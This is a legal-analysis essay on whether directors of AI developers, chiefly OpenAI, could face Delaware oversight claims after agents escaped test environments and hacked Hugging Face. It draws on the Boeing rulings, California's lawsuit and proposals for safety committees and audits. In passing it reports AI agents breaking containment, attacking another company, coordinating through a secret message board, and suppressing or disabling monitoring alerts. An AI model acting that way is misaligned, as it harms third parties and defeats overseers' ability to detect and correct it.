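There is little independent evidence about the earlier warnings. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. They focused on how the agents used a secret message board to coordinate the attack. The analysis is therefore useful evidence about the models, but every warning in the table falls outside the period it covers.

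Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's own report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. The reasoning behind the decision of 27 June matters a great deal to an oversight claim. The responders may have mistakenly thought that the agents were contained. But if they knew about the danger and feared delaying a release, stockholders would want to know who had given them that fear.

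### What stockholders would have to show about the board

None of these accounts shows that a warning reached OpenAI's directors before the attack. Without such evidence, a red-flag claim fails, no matter how much the staff knew.

The warnings would otherwise satisfy a judge better than Boeing's did. Agents got onto the internet without permission in May, and in July agents did so again and attacked another company. Those two incidents are far more alike than debris in an aircraft and a missing bolt. The break-in that responders discovered on 5 July, only six days before the attack on Hugging Face began, was also specific and serious.

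If the directors had received a full report on 5 July, they would still have a defence, because it would also have described the response. OpenAI took the compromised service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used and told the software's maker about the flaw. Under Boeing (2026), a director could reasonably treat this as a problem managers were dealing with. The repair failed almost at once, but Delaware judges do not usually infer bad faith from a failed repair. The directors' position would be weaker if the report had also covered the sightings in May and June, since they would then have known that agents kept finding new ways out.

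The emails to executives do not establish what the board knew, because managers' knowledge does not count as the board's. Sam Altman, the chief executive, is also a director, but the employees who spoke to the New York Times said that he was not closely involved in security. Even if he had read the emails, stockholders would still have to disqualify at least half of the board. The executives who did read them might face their own oversight claim, but the board would normally control it.

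OpenAI's directors could hardly deny having received one warning. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to the board after the deaths of several young people who had used the company's chatbot. MLex (2025) reproduced their statement that the deaths were "unacceptable" and that the company must ensure its AI was safe. But the letter concerned conversations with vulnerable users, and a judge following Boeing (2026) would probably find that too remote from agents breaking into servers. The letter would be much stronger evidence in an oversight suit over chatbot deaths.

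Stockholders could instead argue under the first prong that no one was required to tell the directors when a test model escaped. Boeing's directors lost in 2021 partly because employees' safety complaints had no route to the board. OpenAI's directors would point to the nonprofit's safety committee and its briefings, and say the stockholders were only describing a better system. After the attack, OpenAI wrote new rules on which incidents staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. The most serious alerts now go to staff at any hour, and if staff cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI's description of these rules does not mention a duty to inform directors, although it says the committee provides independent oversight at board level.

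The most useful documents to seek in a books-and-records demand would therefore be the committee's minutes and papers from May to July, the first paper that mentions agents escaping, and anything that shows when each of the company's own directors learned of the escapes. If the directors heard nothing until 19 July, stockholders could argue that the reporting system was poor. If the directors heard in June, they would have to explain what they asked for next.

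### Incidents after July

If the directors did not know of the danger before July, they knew of it after that. Stockholders suing over a later escape could begin their case with the company's public announcement that its models had attacked another firm.

OpenAI's response would help the directors. It locked away the internal model that had driven the attack, delayed its largest planned training run, and began requiring automated monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. OpenAI said this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

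The defence depends on the monitoring continuing to work, or at least on the directors honestly believing that it does. OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A board that learned this would know that models could defeat one of the main safeguards it had been offered after July. If another attack followed and the directors had asked no questions, stockholders would have a stronger red-flag case than they have over Hugging Face.

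A dispute over fired safety staff could also matter. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI had dismissed safety employees involved in investigating the attack. Three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their firings, and the company answered with a staff memo and a public statement. The dispute alone doesn't show that OpenAI punished anyone for raising concerns. In the second Boeing case, Zurn set aside accounts of retaliation because nobody alleged that the directors knew of them. But OpenAI's directors would find it hard to claim they hadn't heard of a controversy in the national press, so stockholders could ask whether the board looked into it.

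### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 defendants he has not yet named. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people, and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

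Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict controls, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. His office also counts at least 80 incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), this figure comes from OpenAI's own reports of losing control of agents during tests and does not represent 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (The Vanguard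 USA, 2026).

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Six days after suing, Bonta wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", as Reuters reported. Delaware law uses the same phrase, but the state's suit is not an oversight claim. The state is suing on behalf of the public, and any money it wins would come from the two organisations it has named. In an oversight suit, the directors would pay any damages to the company.

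It may matter little to Bonta's case whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them. That question would decide an oversight suit, because a director who missed a sign was at worst careless, which is not enough for liability. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta also relies on the fact that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. In a suit against directors, those warnings would show only that the directors knew of a general risk.

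A state victory would not automatically help stockholders. In the Boeing case, Zurn rejected the stockholders' argument that the directors could no longer decide impartially about the oversight claims because the stockholders' federal securities claims had survived dismissal. The federal case concerned what Boeing had told investors about its oversight, not whether the directors tried to oversee safety, and the federal judge had made no detailed findings about what they knew. She contrasted it with suits involving the builder Toll Brothers and the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit, in which federal judges had made specific findings about defendants' knowledge of the conduct at issue. California's case would help stockholders in the same way only if the court made findings about OpenAI's directors themselves.

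The suit may be more useful as a source of documents. The state can seek engineers' messages and test logs that stockholders can no longer easily obtain under section 220, and some of them could become public at trial. The state's suit also adds to the company's losses, which a derivative suit tries to recover. If the court counts each of the 80 incidents as one violation, penalties of $2,500 apiece would come to only $200,000 for each defendant. But the court might count violations differently, and Bonta is also asking OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could be much larger.

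### The red-flag claim against Alphabet's directors

Eslinger (2026) reported on 12 November that a derivative suit in California federal court accuses Alphabet's board of ignoring red flags that the company misleads the public and unlawfully trains its AI models on creative works, images and voiceprints. The stockholder says this has brought a costly "tidal wave of litigation" over copyright and biometric information.

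The Alphabet claim does not concern catastrophic risk, but it avoids two of the problems that defeated Boeing's stockholders, because it alleges breaches of binding law and the warnings and the harm concern the same conduct. Alphabet is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's oversight standard should apply even though the court is in California.

Knowledge is likely to be the harder element for plaintiffs to prove. A lawsuit against the company only alleges a violation, and directors may believe, on their lawyers' advice, that training on such material is lawful. A board that believes this has taken a legal risk but has not consciously ignored a violation. Its defence would weaken if courts began to rule against the company and the company continued the practices they had found unlawful.

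### Can a board keep reading alarming reports and do nothing?

Critics of the ruling could point to improper stamping at Boeing, where employees stamp a record to certify that they have completed a manufacturing step correctly. Some were stamping steps that did not meet requirements. Directors read for months in 2022 that this was a moderate risk with plans to correct it. The 2022 compliance report described new training, a study of the causes and better tools for tracking the work. They read in the 2023 report that the rate of improper stamping had stayed steady since 2021 and that these efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement.

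Zurn still found no red flag and described an ongoing risk that managers were working on step by step. But the risk concerned compliance with certification rules, where she had said the law gives directors less discretion than they have over business risk. If two years without progress are not a red flag, a board could in theory receive the same bad news and a new plan every year and never have to act.

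An AI developer's board might receive a quarterly report that test models had again escaped, with an account of the cause, a patch and a promise of more training. Managers would also decide how to grade each escape, so they could largely determine whether the directors ever saw anything that looked like a red flag.

A plan protects directors only while they honestly believe in it. Boeing's managers had changed their approach between the two reports after finding that employees' confusion about the process caused much of the problem. A third report with the same plan and the same result would be harder to describe as progress. Directors could not rely on a plan if they knew that nobody was carrying it out, or that the company was breaking the law and meant to continue. In the Clovis case, stockholders defeated a motion to dismiss by alleging that the board had seen signs of misreported trial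 results and done nothing.

Treating every alarming report as evidence of bad faith would also discourage candid reporting, because lawyers would advise managers to send directors fewer reports and to soften the rest. An AI company's directors need to hear about tests that went badly, and they are less likely to if each report could be used as evidence against them.

That reply answers only part of the objection. Zurn did not say how many failed repairs turn a yellow flag red, and the line will depend on the judge. But published thresholds make it harder for AI managers to keep grading a problem as yellow. If a framework requires a pause at a certain level and the model has reached it, continuing work while fixing the safeguards breaks the company's own rule, and doing so may now be illegal in California.

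Stockholders would have a better case than they had over Boeing's stamps if a model escaped for the third time through a flaw that managers had twice said they had fixed. After the second escape, the committee's safest course is to ask for something other than another patch, such as an outside test of the repair or a halt until someone has shown that it works, and to record the answer in its minutes.

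## Whether the law rewards building structures for show

If a board can read alarming reports for years, approve a new plan each time and still win in court, directors may have more reason to collect reports than to fix problems. Critics of corporate compliance programmes have worried about this for decades. Applied to oversight claims, their argument has four steps:

1. Courts ask whether a board set up a reporting system and attended to it.
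2. Courts rarely examine whether the system works.
3. Committees, policies and scheduled reports are cheap compared with making a product safe.
4. Boards will therefore pay for committees, policies and reports, and go no further.

In a 2003 article on what she called "cosmetic compliance", the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued that American law reduced companies' liability if they had internal compliance programmes, although there was little evidence that the programmes prevented misconduct. The sociologist Lauren Edelman similarly argued that employers adopted grievance procedures and anti-discrimination policies to signal that they obeyed the law, and that judges came to accept these as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they protected anyone.

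Krawiec and Edelman mainly addressed company liability, whereas an oversight claim targets directors. Boeing's safety committee helped its directors defeat the stockholder suit over the door plug blowout, but it did not protect the company from regulators or prosecutors. The FAA capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 aircraft a month. In 2025, after prosecutors decided that Boeing had breached its earlier agreement, the company agreed to pay another $444.5 million to the families of people killed in the 2018 and 2019 crashes. A company therefore still has strong financial reasons to want safety measures that work, but the charge is that its directors, who are unlikely to pay anything themselves, have weaker ones.

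### What courts check

Critics are largely right about how courts treat a first-prong claim. In Boeing (2026), Zurn quoted an earlier ruling that even for mission-critical operations, oversight law "does not demand omniscience". Zharov's *In Search of the Caremark Junction* (2023) concludes that a company can satisfy oversight law and still break other laws because its general compliance work is ineffective.

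Zharov explains this by asking whose interests the claim protects. People outside the company want it to obey the laws that protect them, whatever that costs. Stockholders want it to spend on compliance in proportion to how close it is to a disaster that would hurt the company. The two groups want the same thing from the board only when such a disaster happens, and Zharov calls this overlap the Caremark Junction.

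He also quotes the 2020 ruling on the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen, in which Glasscock left it to academics to decide whether oversight liability should be seen as "a blunt but useful tool to encourage good corporate citizenship".

The gap between stockholders' interests and the public's is probably widest for catastrophic AI risk. A developer cannot lose more than it owns, while a model that helped someone release a pathogen could cause losses many times greater. Stockholders who cared only about their investment would therefore want less protection than the public would. Even if judges perfectly enforced directors' duties to the company, that difference would remain.

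Courts check whether directors responded honestly to what they learned. The claim against the members of Kandi's audit committee went ahead even though the committee had met. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, a law firm's note by Yim, Cohen and Weiden, describes a more recent example, *Brewer v. Turner* (2025), which concerned Regions Bank. The directors did not ignore warnings about illegal practices, but they took a year and a half to end the practices, and the court thought they had delayed so that the bank could plan how to replace the revenue. McCormick, who heads the Court of Chancery, held that this supported an inference of bad faith. She also accepted that a former executive's complaint could be a red flag, and that several warnings could together amount to a red flag even if none did alone.

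Yim and colleagues see Boeing (2026) as a return to a narrower view of liability. But the two rulings are compatible, because Zurn found no sign that Boeing's directors had decided to let the company keep breaking the law. The Regions Bank ruling suggests that a working reporting system will not protect an AI developer's board if it learns of a violation and keeps the model on sale while looking for other income. But the ruling does not help stockholders sue over a reporting system that misses dangers if the directors believe the system works.

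### What a defence costs

Forming a committee costs almost nothing, but a committee that never meets is a poor defence, as China Agritech's directors found. Directors need a committee that meets, receives papers and keeps minutes. Boeing's safety committee met at least 23 times in 31 months. Meeting that often takes up a good deal of directors' time, but it costs far less than redesigning an aircraft or holding back an AI model for six weeks of tests.

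Board papers also create a legal risk, because stockholders can later use them to show what directors knew. This gives directors a reason to prefer vague reports, which the second Boeing ruling suggests are safer for them than precise ones. The least demanding structure that protects directors is therefore probably a committee that meets every quarter, receives general reports, hears that managers are dealing with each problem and records the discussion briefly.

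An AI developer with such a committee would be hard to sue under either prong and would look responsible to outsiders, who could see the committee's charter and membership but not its papers. This version of the critics' argument is more convincing than the one about empty committees, because courts can already deal with those.

Shapira reports that companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on internal programmes to detect and prevent wrongdoing. That spending is evidence against the idea that boards stop at a committee and a policy, but it does not address Krawiec's complaint that even expensive programmes might not work.

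### What boards have done so far

Blue Bell had no food safety committee in 2015, and Boeing had none for aircraft safety until 2019, although the Caremark ruling dates from 1996. This suggests that oversight law gave boards no strong reason to form committees, possibly because directors saw little need for a defence while courts were dismissing nearly every claim. The incentive should have grown since the Blue Bell ruling in 2019.

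The evidence from AI developers is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic describe regular reporting to directors or a board-level committee. Alphabet and Meta name no board body in their safety frameworks, although they are also Delaware companies and could easily afford one. OpenAI's committee takes its current form partly because two attorneys general imposed conditions on the company's restructuring. The threat of stockholder suits does not explain this pattern well.

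These are only a few companies, and each had its own reasons. A better test would compare how many Delaware boards formed such committees before and after 2019 with the numbers elsewhere, and then check whether accidents or violations became less common. Counting committees would test only whether boards respond to the law, and critics also need to show that the committees do little good.

Legal advice is a more direct sign of what the rulings encourage. Yim and colleagues tell boards to identify the main risks, set up a reporting system, delegate oversight of those risks to committees, consider a regular schedule and keep a record in the minutes. A judge could verify most of this from documents. They also advise directors to seek extra reports when appropriate, consider whether managers' responses are adequate, and make a good-faith effort to end illegal practices in reasonable time. None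 of this is advice to build structures for show, but the list doesn't include testing whether the reporting system would bring bad news to the board.

### How suits can discipline boards that win

Shapira answers the charge partly by explaining the purpose of oversight claims. Directors have strong incentives to remain ignorant of decisions that put profit first, and first-prong claims counter this by making some kinds of ignorance blameworthy. Red-flag claims are meant to combat cosmetic compliance and repeated wrongdoing, since a company that has adopted a programme must also respond to the problems it reveals.

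He also argues that procedural rules have a disproportionate effect on how companies behave. Courts had become more willing to let stockholders inspect internal documents, which made it easier to expose what directors had done. That exposure can embarrass directors even if they never lose a case. Boeing (2021) only decided a motion to dismiss, but it made public that the board had set aside five minutes for a legal memo covering a fatal crash and other matters. Boeing's directors won in 2026, but the opinion still disclosed that two years of work on improper stamping had produced no meaningful improvement.

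Oversight claims can change a company even when they settle. Boeing's directors never went to trial over the 737 MAX crashes, but in the settlement the company received $237.5 million and accepted governance reforms. Zurn quoted an older opinion that described oversight law as "a prod towards the greater exercise of care" in monitoring compliance with legal standards. On that view, the doctrine can work even though stockholders rarely win.

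Shapira's account of document inspection predates the March 2025 amendment to section 220. Some of the most revealing evidence in Boeing (2021) was director Arthur Collins's email about spending a board meeting on quality. Stockholders would have a much harder time getting that email today if the company had kept formal minutes. This reply is now weaker because the threat of exposure depends more heavily on papers that directors and their lawyers expect outsiders to read.

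Legal pressure also does not determine how directors respond. A nervous board might ask harder questions about a model's test results or ask its lawyers for better minutes, and either would improve its defence.

### What Boeing's reforms achieved

Boeing is the obvious case to examine because another accident followed the reforms that stockholders forced on the company. Defenders of oversight law can point to real changes in the board's conduct. By January 2024 the directors were discussing safety at every meeting and reading candid reports about it, whereas in 2018 the board waited almost a month after a fatal crash to hold an optional call.

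Critics can point to the factory, where workers left out the bolts and FAA auditors then found widespread signs of noncompliance. The directors learned of many weaknesses through the new structure, but it did not correct them in time. When stockholders returned to court, the judge treated the structure as evidence in the directors' favour.

Neither side can say how much the stockholder settlement contributed. The board had formed its safety committee in 2019, before the stockholders sued. In January 2021 Boeing also agreed with federal prosecutors to adopt controls over certification and manufacturing records. That May it settled three FAA cases about its suppliers for a penalty of about $27 million, which it could reduce by making corrections. Nor does anyone know how many accidents the reforms prevented, because defects that inspectors catch don't make the news.

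The case supports the critics' claim that judges do not require a system to work. It gives much less support to the claim that boards build systems for show, because Boeing's directors appear to have used theirs. The difference matters for choosing a remedy, since a law against sham committees would not have prevented the bolts from being left out.

### When companies exaggerate their safety work

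A company that builds a structure for show usually wants people to know about it, but boasting about it creates another legal risk, because federal securities law forbids companies to mislead investors on matters important to them. Investors suing under the law's main anti-fraud provision must prove, among other things, that the company made a false statement with a culpable state of mind and that they lost money as a result. They do not have to prove that the board failed to monitor the company.

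FindLaw's *State of Rhode Island Office of the General Treasurer v. Boeing Company* reproduces a federal appeals court's opinion in such a case. Investors led by Rhode Island's treasurer sued over 40 safety statements Boeing's officers made between January 2021 and January 2024, including "Safety dominates Boeing". Boeing's share price fell 8 per cent on the first trading day after the blowout.

Some of the statements concerned "traveled work", meaning tasks that workers finish after the plane has already moved down the assembly line. Boeing said it was eliminating the practice because it hurt quality. A whistleblower said it continued, and the appeals court wrote that it was one cause of the blowout. Zurn had classed traveled work as a business risk in the Delaware case. Directors may tolerate the practice, but the company may not falsely tell investors that it is ending it.

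An AI developer could face a securities suit if it tells investors that its safety committee reviews every release when the committee sees only some of them, even if the committee's work was good enough to defeat an oversight claim. Alphabet and Meta, for example, have publicly traded shares whose price could fall if such a claim were revealed to be false.

Disclosure claims involving Boeing survived dismissal in two Virginia suits, an investors' class action and a derivative suit against directors. In December 2024, the federal judge in the derivative suit let the disclosure claims continue but sent the oversight claims to Delaware as the more suitable court.

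These results support only limited conclusions. In the class action, the trial judge denied the motion to dismiss without hearing argument, remarking only that the complaint had an "extensive amount of detail" and met the necessary requirements. Zurn wrote 44 pages and applied the stricter rules for derivative suits. The Virginia ruling does not establish that Boeing's statements were false.

On 20 July 2026 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, reversed the order that had allowed the investors to sue as a class. Investors need a method of calculating damages that works for the whole class and matches their theory of the fraud, and the judges held that their expert had only listed methods he might use. According to Stempel's Reuters report, the investors also had not shown how much the statements inflated the share price at any particular time. Perera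 (2026) reports in *Full 4th Circ. Won't Rehear Boeing Investor Class Ruling* that the full court declined on 28 October to rehear the case.

The court did not decide whether Boeing had lied, and the investors who brought the suit can still pursue their own claims. But without a class, most investors would have to sue separately, and few have lost enough to make that worthwhile. If the ruling stands, Boeing will probably pay much less.

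Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Debevoise's *Fourth Circuit Decision in Boeing Requires Securities Plaintiffs to Satisfy the Strict Requirements of Comcast* (2026) suggests that defendants may now have stronger ways to defeat class actions, including outside securities law. Kubota and Leopard's *4th Circ. Boeing Class Cert. Ruling May Have Limited Reach* (2026) argues that the ruling depended on very specific circumstances and did not raise the standard. Their article appears on the website of a firm that represented stockholders in the Delaware case, so they have an interest in that reading.

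The investors' mistake looks avoidable. Less than a week after the trial judge approved the class, their expert filed a report that did commit to a method and estimated that Boeing's shares had been overpriced by at least 9.58 per cent. Future plaintiffs could present such a calculation earlier, although a court might still reject the method.

Two further suits in Illinois concern what Boeing said about the 737 MAX. In one, a judge approved a class of investors on 16 March 2026 (Varona, 2026, *Boeing Investors Secure Class Cert. In 737 Max Fraud Suit*). The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for that region, agreed in May to review the decision (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Boeing Wins Review of Investor Class Status in 737 Max Lawsuit*). By 13 November the investors were arguing that the appeal was invalid because Boeing had filed it too early (Perera, 2026, *Boeing Investors Say 7th Circ. Can't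 Hear Class Cert. Appeal*). In the other suit, a group of funds may sue over some statements made after the two crashes but not over the blowout (Chiem, 2026, *Boeing Must Face Trimmed 737 Max Securities Fraud Suit*).

These cases put pressure on companies that exaggerate, but they move slowly and often penalize the wrong people. More than seven years after the second 737 MAX crash, investors are still litigating over what Boeing said about it. The defendants in the Virginia class action are the company and four former officers, so the outside directors who sat on the safety committee have nothing at stake. If the company pays, its current stockholders bear the cost.

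Companies can also avoid this liability by saying less. Boeing argued that many of its statements were too general or aspirational to matter to an investor, and a cautious lawyer might tell an AI developer to stick to statements of that kind. California limits this option by requiring large developers to publish frameworks and forbidding them to mislead the public about whether they follow those frameworks. Elsewhere, a company that fears a disclosure suit might boast less about its safety committee without improving it.

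### A compulsory safety committee

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level AI safety committee. They examined OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, each of which adopted an unusual structure partly out of concern for safety. They ask whether companies that write public-spirited goals into their governance neglect ordinary governance, and whether the structures achieve those goals. They argue that voluntary arrangements have produced conflicts that legislation should resolve.

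A law requiring a board safety committee would help stockholders most where a board has no such committee or never uses it. Directors could no longer argue that the law let them design their own oversight, and ignoring a statutory duty is much easier to portray as bad faith than neglecting a voluntary committee. The effect would be greatest at companies like Alphabet and Meta, whose frameworks name no board body. Neither is a startup, so the law would need to cover large developers generally.

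A statutory requirement to have a committee would do little about committees that exist only on paper. The leading cases on such committees concern audit committees, and Kandi's met only when securities law required it to. A legislature can require a committee to exist and perhaps to meet every quarter, but it can't easily require its members to take an active interest. A compulsory committee might even make a bad board safer from suit, because meeting the statutory minimum would look like a good-faith effort.

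Much would also depend on who sat on the committee. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture capital investors commonly take seats on startup boards and often hold most of the votes. A committee made up of investors' representatives would have a financial reason to approve releases. Independent members would help, but OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that even legal control may not be enough. After its directors dismissed Sam Altman, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned and the company reinstated him.

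### Audits that go to the directors

Outside audits would address the quality of the information directors receive. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but its law does not require the auditor to report to the board. A legislature could require the auditor to give directors the full report and meet them without managers present. Directors would then hear about the company's safety work from someone who is not responsible for it, and could no longer rely only on managers' summaries.

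This would probably change more than a compulsory committee would, because directors would find it harder to stay conveniently ignorant. A director who reads that staff skipped a promised test has a specific warning, often about a breach of binding law, and Zurn's objections to Boeing's general reports would carry less weight. The company's duty to publish a summary would also give stockholders a starting point for a books-and-records demand.

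Auditors need protection from the companies they examine. China Agritech dismissed its auditor after the auditor reported suspicious documents, and at Fuqi the audit committee's advisers stopped work when managers did not pay them. A law could require a developer to tell its directors and the state why it replaced an auditor, and could leave the auditor's payment to the board. Even a well-protected auditor may give a weak framework a clean report if the audit covers only whether the developer followed it.

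### Asking whether anyone tested the system

Judges could also ask whether the board had ever had its reporting system tested, without having to decide how good the system was. Boeing already ran a similar kind of test on its factory floor. A 2022 report to its safety committee described expanding a programme in which the company hid debris in aircraft to see whether inspectors would find it.

An AI developer could test its reporting channels in the same way, by inserting a simulated alert that a model had escaped its test environment and recording whether the alert reached the safety committee, how long it took and whether managers softened it on the way. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's board might learn more from such a drill than from another description of the company's escalation rules. The drill would also be inexpensive, and staff would find it hard to fake the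 results unless they knew it was coming.

Delaware courts are unlikely to require testing under current law. Directors would argue that they had a system, even if it was untested, and that stockholders were only describing a better one. Judges might accept testing as evidence of good faith, but they have given no sign that its absence would count against directors.

Testing would also create a legal risk for boards. Directors who have never tested their reporting system can honestly believe that it works, but if they learn that a simulated alert never reached them and then do nothing, stockholders have evidence of conscious disregard. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against testing. A legislature could remove that disincentive by requiring large developers to run the test and their staff to send the result to the board.
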